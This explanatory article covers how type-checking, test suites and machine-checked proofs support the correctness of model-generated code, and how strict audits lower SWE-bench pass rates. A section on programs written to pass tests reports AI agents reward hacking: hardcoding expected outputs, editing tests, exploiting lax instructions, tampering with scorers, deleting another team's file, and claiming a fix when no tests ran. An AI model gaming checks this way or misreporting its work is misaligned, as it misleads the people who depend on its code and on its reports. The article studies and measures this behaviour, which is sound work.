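# Test suites and formal proofs as evidence that generated code is correct, and how strict end-to-end metrics change reported success

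## What do compilers, tests and proof checkers each say about a program?

Code generation is the task of turning a description in ordinary language into a working program. Large language models now do a lot of it, and researchers measure how well with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with an automatic check for each answer. The check may be a compiler, which confirms only that the answer is a well-formed program. More often it is a test suite, which runs the program on several inputs and compares the results with known answers. Some newer benchmarks instead use a proof checker, which confirms a mathematical argument that the program meets a stated requirement on every permitted input.

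A wrong program can get past several of these checks. Take the task of returning the largest element of a non-empty list of integers, and suppose a model offers this Python function:

```
def maximum(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    return xs[-1]
```

The function returns the last element, so on [5, 3, 1] it gives 1. Anyone who read the code would see that this is wrong, but whether an automatic check catches the error depends on what it compares the function with.

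### Specifications, types and tests

The implementation is the code that runs. A specification is a separate statement of what the code must do, precise enough for a computer to interpret. It usually has two parts. The precondition restricts the inputs, and here it requires that the list is not empty. The postcondition relates the output to the input, and here it requires that the result is in the list and that no element is larger than the result. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) use the same task as an example in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, and they point out that a specification doesn't need exotic notation. Two Python functions that return true or false, one for each condition, are enough.

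Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and F for the program. The program meets its specification when

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, F(x)).$$

If P and Q also capture what the user wanted, the program is semantically correct. That condition can be hard to meet because people's requests are often more ambiguous than they look. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Finding the maximum has no such ambiguity, so the faults below are in the checks, not in the wording of the task.

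The relevant part of compilation is type-checking, which confirms that each operation receives the kind of data it expects. The last-element function type-checks because it takes a list of integers and returns an integer, matching its signature. A function that always returned 0, or one that returned the length of the list, would also type-check. In an ordinary programming language, the type "list of integers to integer" doesn't specify that the result must be the largest element.

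An example-based test pairs one input with its expected output. Suppose a function should return the maximum of a list but returns the last element instead. It passes the tests [1, 2, 3] → 3 and [4] → 4 because the maximum comes last in both lists. A third test, [5, 3, 1] → 5, would expose the fault. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes correctness, which requires a valid output for every valid input, from success on a test-based benchmark, which checks only the finite set of inputs in its suite. If the expected output is right, a single failed test shows that the function is incorrect, however many other tests it passes.

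A machine-checked proof covers all inputs, but only with respect to a particular postcondition. If the postcondition is weakened to "the result is in the list", a function that returns the last element provably satisfies it for every non-empty list. Prasetya and colleagues use this same weak postcondition and observe that it would also accept a program that returned the smallest element. If the full postcondition is restored by adding "and no element exceeds it", no proof can exist for the last-element function, because it returns 1 for [5, 3, 1].

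A test can establish something that a proof leaves open, so the checks can't simply be ranked from weak to strong with proof at the top. In the example, the proof against the weak postcondition covers infinitely many lists, but for [1, 2, 3] it establishes only that the answer is 1, 2 or 3. The test covers that specific list and establishes that the answer is 3. Whether a proof or a test provides more information depends on what the postcondition contains and which inputs the tester chose.

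### How Lean, Dafny and Verus check a program

Two families of tools produce machine-checked proofs about code. Lean belongs to the family of proof assistants, in which a person or a model writes the proof and the machine checks it. Lean is also a programming language, and it treats statements as types and proofs as values of those types, so that checking a proof is itself a kind of type-checking, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains. The weak claim about the last-element function looks like this:

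```
theorem last_mem (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    xs.getLast h ∈ xs :=
  List.getLast_mem h
```

The text before `:=` is the claim. The precondition appears as `h`, a proof that the list is not empty, which anyone using the theorem must supply. The last line is the proof, which here cites a library theorem. Longer proofs usually consist of tactics, commands that transform what remains to be proved until nothing is left. Tactics can be elaborate and contain bugs, but Lean's language reference explains that this does little harm because each tactic must produce a complete proof term. A small program called the kernel, which only checks such terms, then accepts or rejects it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a report on a large Lean proof, adds that independently written checkers can recheck the same proof.

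In benchmark results, type-checking is weak evidence that a Lean program is correct but strong evidence for a Lean theorem. Lean checks both the same way, but a theorem's type usually specifies much more of what must be correct than a program's type does.

Dafny and Verus belong to the other family, annotation-based verifiers. Dafny is a language of its own, which its compiler translates into C#, Java and others; Verus works on programs in Rust, a mainstream systems language. In both, the programmer writes preconditions after the keyword `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. The tool then converts code and annotations into verification conditions, logical formulas that together imply that the code meets its specification, and hands them to an automatic solver, typically one called Z3. Solvers of this type (SMT solvers, for "satisfiability modulo theories") decide many formulas about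 integers, arrays and the like with no human help. The last-element program in Dafny is short:

```
method Maximum(values: seq<int>) returns (max: int)
  requires values != []
  ensures max in values
{
  max := values[|values| - 1];
}
```

The solver has to prove that the index falls inside the list, which Dafny checks automatically and which follows from the precondition. It also has to prove that the element at that index is in the list, which is immediate. If a second `ensures` line requires that no element exceed `max`, the solver has another formula to prove. That formula is false for [5, 3, 1], so verification fails.

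A correct program needs more from its author. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file that ships with the Dafny package, scans the list and keeps the largest value so far. Its loop carries invariants, statements that hold before the loop and after every pass through it:

- `max` is in the list;
- the position `idx` does not go past the end of the list;
- no element before position `idx` exceeds `max`.

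The verifier checks that these hold at the start, when `max` is the first element and `idx` is 0, which makes the third trivially true. It then checks that each pass through the loop preserves them and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. The loop ends only when `idx` reaches the end of the list, so "no element before `idx`" then means "no element at all", as the postcondition requires. The verifier does all this without running the program.

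Without the invariants, the program would be just as correct, but Dafny would reject it because it could no longer connect the loop to the postcondition. According to Dafny's tutorial, a rejection can mean either that the code conflicts with the specification or that the tool could not find the proof. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) notes that a failed verification is therefore usually interpreted as "unknown". Failure to find a proof in Lean is just as inconclusive, but a proof of the opposite would show that the claim is false. For the last-element function, that proof takes one step, because applying the full claim to [5, 3, 1] gives 5 ≤ 1, which is false.

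It is still unclear whether SMT solvers or proof assistants such as Lean suit language models better. In *VERINA*, a Lean benchmark, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that SMT solvers are black boxes, whereas Lean's explicit intermediate steps show where a proof went wrong. However, an SMT solver proves many routine conditions automatically. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) combine the two: an SMT solver proves the conditions it can, and a model proves the rest in Lean.

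### Sound and complete specifications

An accepted proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, barring faults in the checker and constructs that let a proof skip steps, so it is only as informative as the specification allows. A specification is sound if every correct program satisfies it and complete if no incorrect program does, and it can lack either property. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *VeriContest*, a benchmark for Verus, and so does Lahiri.

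For a program that finds the maximum of a list, the postcondition "the result is in the list" is sound but incomplete. "No element exceeds the result" is also incomplete on its own, since a program that added up the absolute values of the elements would satisfy it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) constructs a still weaker postcondition for the same task. It accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 on [5, 3, 7] passes verification.

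Unsoundness can be just as easy to miss. No output for [7, 7] satisfies the specification "the result is in the list and is greater than every other element", so a verifier could never accept the correct program, even though the specification sounds like a fair description of a maximum.

A specification can also go wrong in its precondition. If the precondition permits only lists in ascending order, the program that returns the last element can be proved to meet the full postcondition, because the last element of such a list is the largest. The proof would be valid, but the specification would no longer describe the task.

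For this task, we can prove that the full specification is exactly right. The Dafny example file includes a lemma that any two results satisfying both halves of the postcondition are equal. Since the true maximum satisfies both, no other result can. Harder tasks rarely come with such a lemma, so people test the specification instead. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes one method. Soundness is easy to test by checking that the specification accepts known correct input-output pairs. To test completeness, the method generates wrong outputs, both at random and by making small changes to the right one, and checks whether the specification accepts any of them. For the input [5, 3, 1], changing the output from 5 to 3 is enough to catch the weak postcondition.

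Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently, sometimes in opposite ways, so a reported rate of "sound specifications" means little without the paper's definition. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound when it admits only correct programs, which Lahiri calls completeness. Agarwal and colleagues follow the same usage as Ye and colleagues for postconditions, but their terms for preconditions match Lahiri's. *SpecRL* (2026) measures both properties against the existing code rather than its intended behavior, so by its definition "the result is in the list" is a sound specification of the last-element program, even with its bug.

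### From one program to a success rate

Benchmarks turn verdicts on single programs into percentages, and most use a measure called pass@k: the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. With k = 1 it is the ordinary single-attempt success rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the widely used HumanEval benchmark, supplied the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples from the model for a task, count the number c that are correct, and compute

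$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

then average over the tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. The paper took n = 200, and it counted a sample as correct if it passed the unit tests, which are example-based tests of a single function.

That last choice is separate from the formula. Suppose a model produces ten samples for the maximum task: two do not compile, three return the last element and five are correct. With the two-test suite above, c is 8 and pass@1 is 80%, the same as with a compiler alone. If the benchmark requires a proof against the full specification, c is at most 5 and pass@1 is at most 50%. Pass@1 may be much lower, since the model must also find the proofs. If it finds only one proof, pass@1 is 10%, even though half of the programs are correct.

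Raising k narrows some of these gaps. In the same example, pass@3 is 100% under the tests and 92% under proof, provided all five correct programs come with a proof. Test-based and proof-based scores therefore have to be compared at the same k.

Comparing pass@k scores also requires a consistent definition of an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimator assumes independent draws from the model. Ye and colleagues also use the label pass@k for success within k rounds of repair, in which the model sees Lean's error messages and revises its proof. This is a reasonable measure, and closer to how people work with these tools, but the rounds are not independent, so the formula above does not describe them.

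Some benchmarks require the model to write the specification, the code and the proof, and count a task as solved only if every stage succeeds. The resulting end-to-end success rate can be far below the rate for any one stage, and it does not show which stage failed.

The last-element program would raise a score under one check and lower it under another. This leaves three questions. The first is how strongly each check supports a program's correctness, since a wrong program can pass its tests or a proof check. The second is how reported scores change when one check replaces another, as in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark that asks for proofs on problems taken from HumanEval. The third is how researchers should report compilation, proof and end-to-end rates so that readers don't confuse them.

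## Why does passing a test suite give only partial assurance?

A test suite usually leaves out almost all of the inputs a program must handle correctly. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. The `maximum` function accepts lists of any length, so no amount of time would be enough to test every input.

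Passing tests on some inputs logically implies nothing about the others, because a program could pass every test and still give a wrong answer on any input the suite omits. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a NATO conference in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." This is true of test results alone, but a tester who also knows something about the program, or about how the tests were chosen, can sometimes conclude more.

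### When tests settle the matter

In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart showed that a passed test suite proves a program correct if the tester knows that the rule for choosing the tests is both reliable and valid. A rule might be, for example, "one list with a single element and one longer list". It is reliable for a program if the suites that follow it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one suite that follows it fails. When a rule has both properties, a single passed suite is enough, because if the program were wrong, at least one suite would fail by validity, and every suite would then fail by reliability.

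The example rule is valid for the last-element function because it permits a suite that the function fails, [4] and [5, 3, 1]. It isn't reliable because it also permits a suite that the function passes, [4] and [1, 2, 3]. But we can see this only because we already know what is wrong with the function.

William Howden proved in 1976 that no procedure can produce a conclusive finite test set for every program. Such a set always exists, because one failing input is enough for a wrong program and any input will do for a correct one, but no general procedure can find it. For any program M, we can write a function F that takes a number n and returns 1 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. If F is required to always return 0, then F is correct exactly when M never halts. A procedure that produced a conclusive finite test set for every program would therefore let us learn whether M ever halts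 by running F on its set, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

Howden's result rules out a method that works for every program, but testing can still show that many particular programs are correct. The simplest case is a function with a small input domain. A function of two 8-bit integers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion, which would take four seconds to test at the rate above. If the output depends only on the input, and the tester has a reliable way to check each answer, testing every input amounts to a proof.

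If we know enough about a program's form, finitely many tests can prove it correct even on an infinite domain. Suppose a program should compute 1 + 2 + … + n, which equals n(n+1)/2, and the code makes it clear that the program computes some polynomial in n of degree at most 2. Then passing tests at three different values of n proves the program correct. In general, d + 1 distinct points determine a polynomial of degree at most d. The difference between the program's polynomial and the right one also has degree at most d, so it can't be zero at d + 1 points unless it is zero everywhere.

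Most of the work here comes from knowing the degree. Without that knowledge, correct results at n = 0, 1 and 2 are equally compatible with a program that computes

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + n(n-1)(n-2),$$

which returns 12 instead of 6 at n = 3.

### What random tests support

Where certainty is out of reach, random testing can support a weaker, statistical conclusion. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that the program gives a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from some distribution. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this probability to 5%:

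$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a program passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 passes, the bound is about 0.1%, and lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion passes.

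The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. For example, a function of two 32-bit integers might fail only when they are equal. Under uniform random sampling this happens once in about 4.3 billion draws, so a million random tests would almost certainly all pass. The tester could correctly report a failure rate below three in a million for uniformly random inputs, but a user whose program often passes the function two equal integers would see a much higher rate.

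The derivation also assumes independent tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, examined what happens when a benchmark generates more and more random inputs. They used 1,840 programming-contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each, and measured how often the tests caught a wrong submission. The detection rate rose quickly and then levelled off below 100%. Their explanation is that tests overlap in what they detect. If the average correlation between detections is ρ, then n tests are worth roughly

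$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a million tests do the work of fewer than a hundred. This is an approximation, and for any one faulty program truly independent draws would eventually expose any failure rate above zero. The plateau probably means that the generators hardly ever produced the inputs on which some of the programs fail, which is the problem of the wrong distribution again.

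Benchmark suites are often tiny by these standards. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, according to Ma and colleagues. Eight independent random passes would exclude only failure rates above 31%. Even that weak bound doesn't apply to HumanEval, because its tests were written by hand and the formula needs a known probability of drawing each input. People writing tests by hand easily think of tidy lists such as [1, 2, 3] and [4], and the last-element function passes on these because they are tidy.

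A tester who suspects the fault will choose [5, 3, 1] and find it at once, so a few well-chosen examples can be stronger evidence than thousands of random ones. There is no formula for how much stronger, and readers can't tell from a benchmark score which kind of example the suite contains.

Tests written by a language model also give only partial assurance, because a model that misreads a task can make the same mistake in both its code and its tests. When Ma and colleagues had models write 50 complete tests per problem, many tests had wrong expected outputs, and the suites often caught fewer than 60% of wrong programs. Solutions written by models also did much better on the models' own tests than on official contest tests.

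### Coverage and mutation testing

The number of tests in a suite is a poor measure of their quality, so developers use other measures. One is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It is useful mainly when it is low, because tests can't detect a fault in a line that never runs. High coverage is much less informative. The last-element function has one line in its body, so the single test [4] → 4 gives it 100% coverage. Coverage also can't reveal missing code, so it can reach 100% even if the programmer forgot a case altogether.

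Finer measures of code coverage count branches or whole paths through a program. Full branch coverage requires tests to make each condition both true and false. A program with a loop can have unlimited paths, and a path that gives the right answer for one input may give a wrong answer for another.

A test can also run a line of code without checking what it does. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an example from the web framework Django, where the task was to repair an output object whose `flush()` command had no effect. The command should push waiting text out immediately. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks that a flush reached the underlying output at some point. The model Qwen3-Coder produced a patch that flushes on every write, but the `flush()` command still has no effect. The patch passes because the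 writes before and after the command trigger the event that the test checks for. A correct patch by another model, Devstral, gets the same official results. Clearing the record of events just before calling `flush()` was enough to tell the two patches apart.

Mutation testing examines whether a suite would notice faults. A tool makes many small changes to the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Take a correct version of the maximum function:

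```
def maximum(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose the suite is again [1, 2, 3] → 3 and [4] → 4. Replacing `>` with `<` makes the function return the minimum, and the suite catches it. Replacing the whole condition with `True` makes the function return the last element, and both tests still pass. This surviving mutant shows that the suite needs a list whose largest element isn't last. Replacing `>` with `>=` also produces a mutant that survives, but the function still returns the right answer for every list. Someone has to recognise such equivalent mutants, and no algorithm can do so in all cases.

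Mutation testing works well here because we started from correct code. If we start instead from the faulty function, `return xs[-1]`, and change the index to −2, 0 or 1, the same two tests catch every mutant, so the suite gets a perfect score even though the program is wrong. Mutation testing measures how sensitive a suite is to small changes to the code, but it can't show that the original code was correct. Its usefulness also depends on real faults resembling small edits, and faults caused by a misunderstood requirement usually don't.

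### Programs written to pass the tests

So far the program and the tests have been separate things. The evidence gets weaker when someone uses the tests to produce or select the program. Assume that the tests are right, so that a correct program always passes. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{1}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

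If a program has a 50% chance of being correct before testing, and wrong programs pass 10% of the time, a pass raises that chance to 91%. If wrong programs pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 53%.

Optimising code to pass tests makes wrong code more likely to pass. If each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing, ten independent wrong attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one that passes, and a system that keeps whatever passes will keep it. A coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands on its own) can raise the chance further, since it sees which tests fail and revises its code until they pass. Training that rewards a model for passing tests has a similar effect, because the reward is the same however the code passes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a good score by exploiting the way its work is graded.

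*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents' results on visible tests can differ from how well they do the task. Agents received 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a visible suite that tests features one at a time. A hidden suite then tested the same features in combination. On a task to build a C compiler, one agent used an existing compiler to compute the expected outputs of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

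Such blatant cases were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden results a "reward hacking gap", which seems too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't evidence of reward hacking on its own, and counts only solutions that copy test values or return hardcoded answers. The distinction hardly matters for judging whether the program is correct, though, because the database fails hidden tests either way.

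Adding harder tests to the visible suite cut the gap from 35 percentage points to 9 in the database task but widened it by 25 points in the compiler task. Hidden tests do not catch all cheating either. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that, at least in clear cases, hidden tests added very little to detection by a language model that read the code and judged whether it cheated.

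*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests by violating the written task. It altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3, so that no honest solution could pass. Models were told to follow the written task and to stop if a test was flawed, and every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote special cases for the tested inputs or returned an object programmed to count as equal to any text.

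Some of these passes may not have been deliberate cheating. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the task. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On one set of contest problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under strict ones. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks.

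Those models are now more than a year old, but instructions still affect newer ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 44% (30 of 68) broke it. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, even after seeing another agent's cheat accepted.

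Audits of ordinary benchmark runs show that newer models don't always cheat more. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined runs that had passed. They confirmed a violation only when the record showed that there was a way around the task, that the model intended to use it, and that it bore on the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, another software-repair benchmark, they found violations on 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5, but 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions varied between models, so the exact differences should be treated with some caution.

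Many of these agents had found the official solution in the project's version history. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for solving a task with information the evaluators did not intend the model to have. The copied solution may be right, in which case passing the tests is decent evidence that the program is correct but poor evidence that the model could have written it.

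Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, covers more than coding tests, so its cheating rates can't be compared with those from *ImpossibleBench* or used to estimate how many test-passing programs are wrong. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a high of 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, undermining the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary. To free up disk space, one agent deleted a file that another team was using, which has nothing to do with passing a test suite.

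### The case for tests

Tests do have an advantage over proofs. A test runs the actual compiled program with its real libraries, operating system and hardware, while a proof about source code has to assume that all of these match its mathematical model. In a 1977 memo, Donald Knuth warned a colleague about bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it."

Running the real program has its own risk, because the program can interfere with the test. In one of the Django repairs that Gao studied, the agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed to start. Neither of the two requested suites ran any tests, but the agent still reported the problem as fixed. Reports of test results therefore have to distinguish tests that failed from tests that never ran.

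Tests also need no formal specification. It takes care to write a postcondition that is both sound and complete, as the list [7, 7] showed, but almost anyone can see that the maximum of [5, 3, 1] is 5. Such examples can also expose a faulty specification. A complete formal specification may be impractical for a web page or a printed report, but a developer can still write down a few inputs and what should appear. When a test fails, the developer has a specific input to work from, while a rejection from Dafny can be inconclusive.

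## How often are programs that pass their tests wrong?

To estimate how often programs that pass their tests are wrong, researchers check them again with more tests, human review or a formal specification. Their estimates range from less than a tenth of passing programs to more than two thirds. The studies use different programs, different tests and different standards for calling a program wrong.

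The simplest way to recheck a program is to run more tests on it. In 2023, EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. It made small changes to existing inputs and ran a correct solution on each new input to get the expected output. Ma and colleagues report that pass rates fell by 15%, so some programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

The same researchers found larger gaps in LiveCodeBench, which already uses many automatically generated tests. They submitted model-written solutions that had passed to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

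### Audits of SWE-bench

Each repair task in SWE-bench gives the model an issue (a problem report from an open-source project) and the project's code from just before its developers fixed the problem. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests used to grade it. The patch must pass both the tests that failed before the developers' fix and those that already passed.

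*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined patches that had passed their tests. It classed 31% of them as suspicious because the tests were too weak, and in 33% of cases the issue or its comments had revealed the solution. When the affected issues were removed, one GPT-4 agent's success rate fell from 12.5% to 4.0%. Much of that drop does not come from wrong programs, since a patch copied from the comments may well be correct.

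Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, generated new tests to compare passing patches with the developers' fixes, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. They inspected the differing patches by hand and could confirm only 28.6% of them as certainly incorrect, or about 8% of all passing patches.

Other audits have looked for the opposite mistake, tests that reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company tried to remove such tests in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three to a problem, and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped using this benchmark in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently.

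Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems audited. In 35.5%, the tests required specific function names that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked unrelated features. Several models could also reproduce the developers' exact fixes, which suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training. OpenAI had selected problems that a model struggled with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have flawed tests.

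OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI described a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that people shouldn't trust any leaderboard without a public record of such audits, including any hidden requirements in the tests.

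### How SWE-Proof specifies real issues

Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified as a source of realistic tasks. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for all of the benchmark's 500 issues, which come from 12 Python projects. The median fix adds four lines and removes two. The median issue has 50 hidden tests that must keep passing but only one that must go from failing to passing, so often only one test checks whether the patch has solved the problem.

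In one reported issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the smallest box that contains every point, which means that every point must lie inside the box and each side must touch at least one point. This applies the earlier specification of `maximum` to each edge.

Language-model agents with access to the issue, the developers' fix and the hidden tests wrote a version of the specifications for each of three verifiers. Two of these rely on an SMT solver: Nagini, which checks Python code with added preconditions and postconditions, and Velvet, which checks programs in a small language built inside Lean. The third is Lean itself, in which an agent wrote the proof directly.

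A fix usually calls functions that it does not change, and specifying all of them would take far too much work. The researchers instead wrote the facts that the proof needs about these functions as axioms, which are assumptions the verifier accepts without proof. For example, the Matplotlib fix calls a function that selects points, and the researchers assumed that this function returns every point when told to keep them all.

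A false axiom could let a worthless proof pass, so agents tested each axiom by running the real function on random and hand-picked inputs. They revised the axiom if any result contradicted it or if it was too weak to complete the proof. The Nagini versions needed 264 axioms in total and the Lean versions only 3. In Lean, an agent could often define the unchanged function outright or prove the theorem for every possible version of it.

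Each specification then had to pass a series of checks, which the researchers call gates. The main ones were:

- The verifier accepts a program with the fix and rejects one with the original bug.
- The verifier rejects at least 80% of the mutants of the fixed program. Across all the specifications, it rejected 99%.
- The fixed program gives the same results as the developers' code on a large set of generated inputs, usually at least 100,000.
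- Language models acting as auditors fail to write a wrong program that the verifier accepts, and fail to find correct behavior that the specification forbids.
- The specification does not reveal more about the fix than the issue does.

The auditors' attacks led to changes to the specifications. In one Django issue, a shortcut for deleting a single database record left the deleted object's identifier in memory, and the developers fixed this by adding one line that clears the identifier. An early specification of this fix accepted wrong programs that relied on information available only through an extra database query, which one of Django's tests forbids. The researchers rewrote the specification so that programs could not read that information.

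Auditors then wrote 20 candidate programs for the new version, and the verifier accepted one. The accepted program cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the database rejected the deletion. When the researchers turned this program into a patch, it passed the hidden tests. The program was a correct solution that differed from the developers' code, so a good specification should accept it.

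The verifier checks a separate program rather than the Python patch itself, and language-model judges decide whether the patch does the same thing. Ma, Mikek and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a proof and a working patch rests on tests and audits. They also could not specify 22 of the 266 Python tasks they tried from SWE-Bench Pro with any verifier, mostly because the change only moved or renamed code, which these specifications cannot express.

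### How many of Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches were wrong?

Ma, Mikek and colleagues evaluated one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on all 500 issues. The agent could run the project's existing tests but not the hidden ones, and the researchers removed the version history that would have revealed the fix. Given only the issue, the agent passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of issues.

A language model then searched for inputs that each passing patch handled incorrectly. A finding counted only if a new test failed on the agent's patch and passed on the developers' fix. After this audit, 58.2% of issues still counted as solved.

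The researchers describe the loss as about a quarter of the test-passing patches, but this understates it. They subtract 58.2 from 85.0 to get 26.8, which is a percentage of all 500 issues. Only 425 patches had passed the tests, and 291 of them survived the audit, so the share of passing patches that failed it is

$$\frac{425-291}{425}=\frac{134}{425}\approx 31.5\%.$$

There is also some doubt about whether the audit behind this figure took place. The researchers write in one passage of the appendix that they had not run it on the unaided patches, but elsewhere in the paper they list it as complete and report the result.

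A similar experiment suggests that the figure is at least plausible. In it, the agent wrote its own requirements in structured English before writing a patch, and 421 patches passed the hidden tests. The audit rejected 135 of them (32%) as faulty according to the main results, or 122 (29%) according to the appendix.

The loss was much larger on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent passed the hidden tests on 61.2% of 242 tasks, but the audit rejected about 72% of the passing patches, which left 17.4% of tasks solved. The developers' fixes in this benchmark change about 146 lines on average, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that the hidden tests cover a smaller part of these larger changes. A larger patch can also differ from the developers' fix in more ways without being wrong.

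### Does a specification help the model?

The researchers also gave the agent a specification in some runs and asked it to write one in others. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, with a range where they used all three verifiers.

| Agent's starting point | Passes hidden tests | Also passes a further check | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% | Audit |
| Issue; writes its own English requirements | 84.2% | 57.2% | Audit |
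| Issue; writes its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% | Proof |
| Issue and supplied English requirements | 97.8% | 80.0% | Audit |
| Issue and supplied formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% | Proof |

In every row except the first, the two percentages come from separate runs, so the second can be slightly higher than the first. "Proof" means that the agent's program met the specification, its patch passed the hidden tests, and the judges agreed that the two matched.

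Supplying a formal specification raised the pass rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. Part of this gain came from showing the agent which functions to change. In the main results, the pass rate was 88.2% when the agent was told only where to edit, so the rest of the specification appears to add about 7 points. In the appendix, the difference is about 4 points, with four Nagini runs averaging 92.3% for location alone and 96.4% for the full specification. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying a formal specification didn't help. The pass rate was 55.8–59.9% with the specification and 61.2% with the issue alone.

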